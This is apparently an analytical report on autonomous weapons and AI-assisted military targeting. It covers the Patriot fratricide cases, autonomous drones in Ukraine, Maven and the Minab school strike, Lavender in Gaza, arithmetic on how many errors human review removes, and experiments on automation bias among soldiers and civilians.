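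The board estimated that some 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very rare failures could kill. If each of a million observations carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 63%. The IFF failures, however, were hardly rare or surprising. The encrypted mode had performed badly in many training exercises, yet the armed forces went to war without a proper fix, and the board could not understand why nobody had pushed one through.

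The board recommended fixing IFF, adding safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control over the battery. More control would help only if the crews had the skills to use it. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted in a briefing that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had weakened.

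### Autonomous attack in Ukraine

The most common form of autonomy in Ukraine is guidance for the last stretch of an attack. An operator picks a target on the drone's video, the software locks on, and the drone can keep following it after jamming cuts the link. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation by an independent Russian news site, describes this as the only large-scale use of machine vision in attacks up to that point. This keeps a person in the loop, as with a fire-and-forget missile. The operator was looking at the target moments before, but the software can still shift to a neighbouring vehicle, and nobody can call off the attack if a civilian walks up after the link has gone.

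There is much less evidence for a test near Bakhmut in which drones reportedly killed soldiers without a person selecting the targets. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. New Scientist reported it on June 10 in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), about two years after the test. According to SOFX's *Ukraine's AI Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control*, ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a designated area and then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which their software found and attacked targets by itself. Nobody could watch the attack, and operators later inspected the area with piloted drones and concluded that the quadcopters had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck.

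*Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by UNITED24 Media, an outlet linked to the Ukrainian government, points out that Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest. Small Wars Journal reports that the drone maker wants Ukraine to change its rules against fully autonomous targeting and is building an autonomous battery of 64 interceptor drones. The story is plausible, but on a battlefield full of drones and artillery it is hard to establish afterwards which weapon killed whom.

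If the account is accurate, the drones were limited to a set area but had almost no target profile. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Such a weapon might be defensible on a stretch of front where no civilians remain, but it would also attack wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects, and any Ukrainians who had moved forward. Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stage, according to UNITED24 Media. The rule apparently allows experiments, since former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems that select targets independently in occupied Crimea, as Meduza reports.

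The third case is the best documented, though much of the evidence comes from one side. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian officials later showed New York Times reporters the wreckage of two other drones, and the reporters photographed an Nvidia computer inside each. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its Jetson Orin, a robotics module that costs a few hundred dollars.

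Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators say that the drones had no antennas for contact with an operator and that the group of about six transmitted no radio signals. They also say that the computer was unencrypted and held terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of objects to attack. They conclude that operators sent the drone to the gas station, where its software was to pick the final target, probably propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians.

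The computer alone is weak evidence, because it could also guide a drone towards a target an operator had picked. The missing antennas and the radio silence are better evidence, but Ukraine is the only source for both, and the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Drones steered through a fibre-optic cable are also silent, although investigators would probably have found the spool. Some evidence of Russian work on such weapons comes from neither government. Anthropic reported that Russian freelancers had used its model Claude while working on an autonomous kamikaze drone swarm, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. No public evidence connects the freelancers to this attack. The Ukrainian account is probably right, but Russia's tests and the software's performance remain largely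 unknown.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The immediate cause of the deaths was therefore apparently the failure to clear the building, not a misclassified target. A route away from housing might have saved them, but a better target profile would not have. Whoever planned the attack had also chosen a gas station in a city. Limits serve the intentions of the people who set them, so they don't protect civilians from a force willing to hit such places.

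### Whether limits are enough

Supporters of prior limits can point out that an officer is free to use these weapons only where targets are easy to distinguish. A warship far out at sea can let its guns fire automatically at anything approaching at missile speed, because almost nothing else moves that fast. A munition that searches an empty valley for military radars for ten minutes is a similar case. If the area is too busy or the information too old, the officer should not launch. On this view, existing law is sufficient because commanders remain responsible for the weapons they deploy and the precautions they take beforehand.

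Supporters can also fairly reply to those who demand a person at the controls that a person may do no better than the software. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide and trusted a misleading icon out of habit. Tighter criteria, written months earlier by people with time to think, might have saved the Tornado even if the crew had acted the same way that night.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues the opposite. Once jamming cuts the link, only decisions made before launch can count, and nobody has yet seen what the weapon will hit. The software has been trained to recognise a category of target, but the law requires attackers to verify the actual target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that learning systems can behave in ways their designers did not foresee, and that it may be impossible to find out afterwards what the drone detected. Prosecutors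 would also struggle to show that a commander intended deaths that nobody could have predicted.

Unpredictable software is a weaker objection to a munition that matches radar pulses than to one that recognises vehicles with a neural network, but civilian movement is a problem for both. In the worked example, the officer halved the area so that the munition would pass only 10 civilian objects. That calculation was correct at launch, but if 10 more cars drive in over the next ten minutes, the risk rises from 18% back to 33%, even though the munition stays inside its area, keeps to its time limit and attacks only what appears to match its profile.

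Shorter flights reduce this problem, and so do abort rules that respond to change. Engineers could program a munition to abort if its camera detects many more vehicles than the officer expected, or if visibility drops below the levels tested. Such rules are worth having, but they rely on the same sensors that may be failing, and software often assigns high confidence to things unlike its training data. Where civilians come and go, a better safeguard is to have someone look at the target shortly before impact, as operators of lock-on drones already do. If jamming prevents this, a force can still use the munition at sea or in an empty valley, but it has a poor case for using it near a town.

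## Human approval of targets proposed by software

Someone who reviews a target shortly before impact can protect civilians only if they can recognise when the target is wrong. With decision-support software, the person who approves a strike usually sees a target file that other people and several programs have put together, and the file may omit much of what they need to know.

### From raw data to an approved strike

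Suppose an air force is looking for enemy missile storage sites, and its software proposes a walled compound at the edge of a town. The best-documented software of this kind is the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes it using public demonstrations, news reports and unpublished Palantir documents.

In 2024 the Maven system at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, which analysts see on one map. Central Command also keeps a database of thousands of potential targets and "no strike" lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. The compound may be in the database because it was a barracks ten years ago, and an analyst who sees its marker on the map may not notice how old the entry is. Somebody also chose which sources to connect, and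 if the town's list of schools isn't among them, studying the map for longer won't help.

Computer-vision models then search the images for familiar kinds of object and draw a yellow box around each one. An analyst can confirm or correct the label. Such models normally give every candidate a score and draw a box only if the score is above a threshold that somebody has set. A low threshold produces too many false alarms, but a high one hides real objects, perhaps including the school bus that would have raised doubts about the compound. The scores can also be badly wrong. Military Times' *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán* reports that in 2021 an experimental US Air Force system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90%.

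Even when software labels an object correctly, the label does not show what people are doing with it. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the men inside were farm labourers on their way home. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. On Shabibi's account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people mistakenly treated it as a threat.

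The software then ranks the targets. In the war with Iran, Maven used Anthropic's model Claude to suggest hundreds of targets, give their coordinates and order them by importance, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. In the example, the analyst sees that the compound is 40th out of 400. The list doesn't show that it would have been 200th if the software had given less weight to an old report. If the staff have time for only the first 100, the other 300 are in effect rejected because of their rank, without anyone looking at them.

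To nominate the compound, staff prepare a file with its location, a description, the evidence and a suggested weapon. Maven can propose and rank aircraft for the strike by distance, fuel and time to reach the target. A specialist called a weaponeer matches a munition to the building, and planners put the strike into an air tasking order, typically for two days ahead. By this stage a chain of inferences has become one phrase, such as "missile storage site", which doesn't show their combined uncertainty. Suppose the software identified a missile truck, linked the truck to an intercepted call and linked the call to the compound, with a 90% chance of being right at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

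Analysts and lawyers then review the file. The analysts can reopen the video, check the no-strike lists or ask for newer images. The lawyers test the proposed attack against the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, but they mostly have to rely on the file for the facts. Human Rights Watch warns that the people deciding may be unable to check whether the information they are given is correct. For example, the model may produce no readable reasoning, its method may be a trade secret, or the reviewer may have had no training in how the system fails.

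Finally, a commander approves the strike, rejects it or asks for more information. The software has already influenced where the staff looked, what they called the compound, which other targets they compared it with and which weapon headed the list. The commander can still ask how anyone knows what the compound is used for today, which is probably the most useful question but takes time to answer.

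### Maven's growth and the war with Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it had far more drone video than analysts could watch. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. In February 2024 a Central Command official said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for a round of strikes in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, the US military had never before said this publicly about particular strikes.

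Use has grown quickly since then. The Maven Smart System reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief says the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget.

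The war with Iran began on February 28, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They hit 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. In *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House subcommittee that Maven and a related data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Admiral Brad Cooper makes a similar claim about speed in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* and says humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

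Neither official identified which step now takes seconds, so these statements don't show that commanders approved strikes in seconds. The number of targets is also a poor guide to how many the software proposed. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, states that Maven supported almost all of the American strikes. But "supported" could mean anything from finding a target to suggesting an aircraft. Many fixed targets probably came from a list the United States had built over decades, according to the former military leaders interviewed for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Reviewers could have checked those targets long before the war.

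Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claims that preparing 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003 and one person two weeks in 2026, according to Rudaw. At 40 hours a week, that is 50 to 100 hours of work per target in 2003 and about five minutes in 2026. These are a vendor's figures, and they presumably leave out the time lawyers and commanders spend reviewing the file afterwards. Much of the old work was collecting data, which nobody needs to do by hand if software does it well. Still, if the figures are roughly right, that one person can have spent little of those five minutes questioning the data.

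### The school in Minab

The strike on the school in Minab on the first day of the war is the clearest known case of a wrong target being approved. According to Just Security, a preliminary US military inquiry traced the error to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Military databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility after it had become a school.

There were several chances to catch this. Years earlier an analyst had noticed changes at the site and written a note, but investigators found that others missed it, partly because the relevant systems were not connected (The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times). CNN's sources described alerts in the target-development platform warning that the intelligence was old and needed rechecking. Senior officers bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before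 deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) adds that the officers did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war. Someone familiar with the strike told The Washington Post (2026) that there was at first some confusion about why the building was on the list.

Semafor's sources blame people, not AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, reports that Bloomberg's sources say an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old satellite images and staff cuts. These accounts are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest. People created the wrong entry and ignored the warnings, but trust in the software may explain why nobody felt the need to look again. By late September,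 the Pentagon had not published its findings.

Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in civilian use, but it still cannot correct the official databases. These changes seem good, although the CNN report suggests that more warnings will not help if commanders are free to ignore them.

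Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill that three members of Congress introduced in July 2026. For five years, it would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, except in missile defence. The rule would catch some detection errors, but in Minab the outdated database entry was itself a non-AI source. The second source also has to be recent and independent of the first.

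### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Nearly all public information about how Israeli officers reviewed AI-generated targets comes from the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. They reported in November 2023 on Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets, and in April 2024 on Lavender, which proposes people.

Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants, and people with high scores became potential targets. At one point the list reportedly held as many as 37,000 names. That number depended on the cutoff for a high score, so whoever set the cutoff made much of the decision about whom to consider killing before any officer reviewed an individual case.

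According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, early in the war the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or check why the software, Lavender, had chosen a person. One source described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to make sure the person was male. The sources accepted that Lavender was right only 90% of the time. The magazine, as quoted by Common Dreams, took this to mean that 10% of the people marked for killing were not members of Hamas's military wing.

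These figures come from six unnamed intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham. The Guardian also published their accounts but had received them from Abraham, according to The Washington Times (2024), so its report was not independent confirmation. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify them. The accounts have some support from an Israeli intelligence source who told Middle East Eye in 2023 that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", as The Conversation recounts.

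The Israeli military disputes the reports. It says analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. It also says its strikes are directed only at military targets and operatives. According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, the military describes the software as an intelligence management tool that shows correlations in data.

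The denial describes what the rules require, while the officers describe what they did, so both could be true. The officers' account seems credible because it is firsthand and doesn't flatter them. But the 20-second figure is one person's description of their own habit, not a measured average. The 10% is an error rate for the software's list, and nobody has published how many of those errors led to strikes.

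At 20 seconds each, checking all 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the 10% error rate held across the list, 3,700 people would have been listed wrongly. Confirming that a target is male would remove any women among them but none of the men. One officer defended accepting the errors, saying that "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target". The officer thought careful checks on low-ranking militants were not worth the manpower.

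### How many errors review removes

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 900 are correct and 100 are wrong. (These numbers are invented, though the error rate is the one reported for Lavender.) Reviewers catch 30 of the wrong targets and mistakenly reject 45 of the correct ones. They therefore approve 70 wrong targets and 855 correct ones, or 925 in all. The share of approved targets that are wrong is

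70 / 925 ≈ 7.6%.

Without review, the error rate would have been 10%. The review was worth doing because it stopped 30 wrong strikes, but it removed less than a third of the errors.

The table shows what happens if the reviewers catch more or fewer errors but still reject 45 correct targets.

| Wrong targets caught, out of 100 | Wrong targets approved | All targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
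|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 875 | 2.3% |
| 30 | 70 | 925 | 7.6% |
| 10 | 90 | 945 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 95 | 950 | 10.0% |

In the last row, reviewers reject 5% of the wrong targets and 5% of the correct ones, which is no better than rejecting targets at random. They can cite the 50 targets they rejected as proof that they are exercising judgement, but the error rate among approved targets is the same as it would be without any review.

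A higher volume of targets leaves reviewers less time to check each one, which can let more errors through. Twenty reviewers who each work eight hours have 9,600 minutes in total, or nearly ten minutes for each of 1,000 targets. With 5,000 targets, the daily rate the Washington Post reportedly gave for Maven after it gained language models, they have less than two minutes each. If 10% of proposed targets are wrong and the reduced time lowers the share of errors reviewers catch from 30% to 10%, they approve 450 wrong targets instead of 70, a more than sixfold increase from five times as many targets.

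The table shows only whether the target was what the file described, not whether civilians were killed. An approved error does not always kill a civilian, since the building may be empty or the crew may call off the attack, and a strike on a correct target can kill people nearby.

### Does software leave more time for checking, or less?

Critics think human approval becomes a formality when there are too many targets. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control, because AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, takes Gaza as a warning that even a flexible American standard of judgement can become nominal oversight in a long war. RUSI suggests that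 reviews are hurried because of a combination of automation bias, pressure to approve a certain number of targets, and fatigue.

The case for software starts with the failings of the old process. Analysts watched drone video for sixteen hours a day, according to Stanley, and some footage went unwatched. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, says that staff spent 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* argues that decision-support software can speed up two other military processes, ammunition supply and air sortie planning, with fewer people while maintaining human judgement. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir has also begun to promote its targeting software as a way to protect civilians. Minab supports this argument to some extent, because software that connected the analyst's note to the target file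 might have saved the school.

Cukor's figures allow a rough estimate of how software changes the time spent analyzing each target. A team with 100 hours would spend 97 collecting data and 3 analyzing it. If software halves the collecting time, the team has about 51 hours for analysis, or 17 times as much per target if the number of targets stays the same. However, CSIS credits Maven with a tenfold increase in the number of targets US forces can strike in a day. At that rate, each target would get less than twice the original time. An intelligence official quoted by CSIS thinks language models add a further fivefold increase in speed. If commanders used all of that extra speed for more targets, each would get about a third of the original time.

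The software can free time for checking, but commanders decide how to use that time. In the war with Iran, they seem to have used much of it to strike more targets. The Pentagon has also cut staff whose job was to check targets. WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* explains that the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams help make sure that targets are military sites, contribute to no-strike lists and suggest smaller weapons. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to The Intercept (2026).

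Records from Somalia offer one of the few comparisons of strikes before and after Maven. Airwars counted 64 alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017, and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties rose from about one in seven to more than one in five, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises Shabibi's investigation.

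This does not show that Maven caused the increase. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where looser rules applied. Nobody outside the military knows which strikes used the software. But the figures do not support the claim that Maven reduced harm.

Harm can also rise while accuracy improves. A force that strikes 100 targets with a 10% error rate makes 10 mistakes. If better software and careful review cut the rate to 2.3% but the force strikes 875 targets, it makes about 20. The extra strikes may sometimes shorten the war and save lives overall, but that is an argument about strategy, not about the quality of the review.

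### The missing data

Three kinds of data would do much to settle this dispute. The first is the rejection rate at each stage, with the reasons. A reviewer who rejects nothing in 1,000 files is probably not checking them, although the last row of the table shows why a higher rate proves little by itself. The second is the time spent on each decision, including whether the reviewer opened the underlying video or only the summary, which the software could easily log. The third and most important would come from an audit in which people who had no part in the approvals check a random sample of approved targets against everything learned later.

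No armed force appears to publish any of these. Stanley's statement to Congress gives the number of targets, the number of users and the gain in speed, but nothing on errors or rejections. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven has performed in Iran, according to Al-Monitor (2026). *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) notes that the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven's algorithms remains classified. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. Newer models are surely better, and those figures are for recognising objects, not for approved targets.

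A June 2026 draft amendment on the House Rules Committee (2026) website would require an unclassified report on the accuracy of military AI tools, including false positives and false negatives. Armed forces have a fair reason to keep some of this secret, since an enemy who knew which conditions cause the software to make errors would try to create them. That is a much weaker reason for withholding the yearly rejection rate for proposed targets or the median time per review.

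Forces could also use peacetime exercises to measure how well their reviewers catch errors. They could mix in files they know to be wrong, count how many the reviewers reject, and then repeat the exercise with two minutes per file instead of ten.

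## Trust in machines and cohesion in units

An exercise with planted errors would show whether reviewers rely on their software too much or too little. Researchers treat this as a question of trust, the willingness to depend on something that could fail. Reliance is the act of depending on it, such as approving a target because the software proposed it. A soldier who distrusts a drone may still rely on it because they have nothing else or because an officer ordered them to use it. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College warns that officers may approve systems they don't trust.

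Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the system is in the task at hand. Imagine an analyst who identifies aircraft correctly 80% of the time and a program that does so 90% of the time. (These numbers are invented, and the errors are independent.) When they disagree about whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, one of them must be right. The chance that it is the program is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 69%.

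The analyst should normally accept the program's answer. But if the enemy starts flying a type of aircraft that is new to the program, and the program's accuracy drops to 60%, the chance falls to 27% and the analyst should stick with their own answer. An analyst who always defers will over-rely on the program once the new aircraft appear, and one who never defers will under-rely on it before then.

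Over-reliance can lead people to follow wrong advice, as the Patriot crews did in 2003, or to miss something because the machine raised no alarm. Psychologists call these errors of commission and omission. Under-reliance can also be deadly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output.

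### What makes people trust a machine too much or too little

Early automation researchers pictured an operator who supervises a capable machine and steps in when it fails, an arrangement that Chiou and Lee call supervisory control in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students without an automated aid caught 97% of the events they were supposed to notice. Students with the aid caught only 59% of those events when the aid failed to report them. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

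Greater reliability can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more such errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This makes sense, because checking a highly accurate aid rarely turns up a mistake. The people who review a very good targeting system may therefore be the least prepared for its occasional mistake.

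Chiou and Lee warn that too much information can also tire people and tempt them to hand the machine both the work and the feeling of responsibility.

Visible errors have the opposite effect. In three studies published in 2003, Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs, with help from an automated detector. The students trusted the detector at first. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation restored their trust even when that trust was unwarranted.

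People who learn how their decisions turned out should be able to correct both kinds of mistake, but targeting staff may get very little feedback. An analyst who approves the wrong building may never find out, and a bomb that lands where the crew aimed it looks like a success whether or not the target was correct. Staff then have to base their trust on the system's reputation or the absence of complaints.

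### Experiments on military decisions

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. The researchers recruited about 9,000 ordinary adults in nine countries and taught them to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly obscured aircraft. In most rounds they then received a second opinion from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing.

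Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the predicted rate of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

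The curve is plausible but not very steep, and only 25 participants were at its upper end, with both AI knowledge questions answered correctly. The curve also counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a higher rate is not necessarily worse. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice.

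People who had done well in practice switched answers less often. After AI advice, those with a perfect practice score switched 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got nothing right. Participants followed the well-tested human analyst most often, but when the adviser was still being tested, they preferred the algorithm to the human.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and civilians did so in 9.0%. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed its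 advice about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%.

The cadets were also, rightly, nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was well tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm. Neither factor affected the civilians in this comparison.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but they acknowledge they cannot prove it. They surveyed the civilians in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets three years later. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The cadets were also far better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%, although the gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

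The paper's other main finding is that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. These figures are probably too high. The paper describes the analysis as limited to advice that contradicted the participant, but it counts 516 trials for cadets. That is almost every easy trial with AI advice, since 236 cadets played five easy rounds each and received advice in 44% of them, or about 519 trials. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, where keeping the same answer is not a rejection.

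*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is the study closest to real targeting. It used a close replica of a military decision-support system. According to the abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers rather than the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias.

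This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to a computer. But the study compares two sources of advice and doesn't test whether people notice bad advice. A participant who approves too many strikes recommended by both sources would show no preference for the machine but would still be a poor check on it. Shereshevsky describes the research as a single study with clear limitations.

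For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets in Australia short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops. The cadets controlled a remote gun and were allowed to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some films carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. What the stranger was holding often affected whether cadets made the correct decision, but the labels, right or wrong, had no statistically significant effect.

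The cadets could see the stranger for themselves, and the researchers had warned them that the labels might be wrong, so they had little reason to use the labels. The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. By contrast, an analyst who receives a finished target file may be looking at a building only because the software selected it.

These results are hard to reconcile with the Israeli officers' accounts of approving targets in about 20 seconds. One explanation is that the accounts are misleading. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports about Lavender were probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the officers were following a procedure, and an experiment on individual psychology would not detect the problem.

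Another explanation is that the experiments measure first encounters. Participants made a dozen or so decisions, knew that researchers were watching, and had no quota to meet. Reviewers in a war may see hundreds of apparently correct recommendations before a wrong one. The older research found people least watchful in that situation. Both explanations could be partly true. The experiments show that over-reliance isn't inevitable, but they are weak evidence of how a reviewer would behave in the third month of a campaign.

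The studies also did not test the newest kind of adviser, a language model that can answer objections. Participants saw only a label, a recommendation or a target file. Someone who asks a language model to justify a target may learn about a real weakness in the evidence, or may get a more persuasive argument for a mistaken recommendation.

### Which remedies work

Explanations can increase misplaced trust, although people often propose them as a remedy for it. In the Israeli experiments, more detail made personnel as willing to act on the software's intelligence as on a human officer's, which is an improvement only if the software is reliable enough to justify that trust. The students in Dzindolet's study also became more trusting after an explanation, including when they shouldn't have. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations can increase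 misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

Romeo and Conti found more promise in designs that make people check the output independently. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people on choosing healthier meals, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making participants think before accepting an AI's suggestion, such as having them decide first. These methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them least. Horowitz and Kahn also had participants answer before they saw any advice, which may be one reason so few of the cadets followed bad advice. An armed force could easily require people to judge a single image before seeing the software's answer, but this is harder to do with a list of targets that exists only because the software produced it.

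In 2000 Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. They also found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong instructions and to miss events, which casts doubt on procedures that rely on a second signature. In a separate study, making people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced both kinds of error.

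Telling people how well a system has been tested seems to help those who know what testing means, judging by the West Point cadets. A general warning that the system can make mistakes is less precise. Dobos and colleagues suggest that their warning may have led cadets to ignore the labels altogether, in which case the software gave them no help.

Chiou and Lee doubt that better information will be enough, because some military decisions remain uncertain however much people know. They want designers to pay more attention to how a system responds to its user. For example, it should tell the user when a task is beyond its abilities, detect when the user has missed a warning, and avoid interrupting at a bad moment. They are developing a five-criterion rating scale from these ideas but have not yet tested it with users. One risk is that users may trust a machine that responds helpfully more than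 its accuracy justifies.

### What officers and the public say

Attitude surveys record what people think they would accept, which may differ from what they do when they receive a recommendation. In October 2023 Lushenko surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI technology that the Army was using in a large war, and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including purpose, precision, autonomy and the number of civilians killed, so Lushenko could estimate each one's effect on trust.

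*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports officers' trust on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral. Average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with a person. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so more human control did not always increase trust. Trust rose from 0.59 at moderate precision to 0.70 at the highest level. Officers trusted systems less for strikes than for intelligence collection, and trusted strike systems even less when they were fully autonomous.

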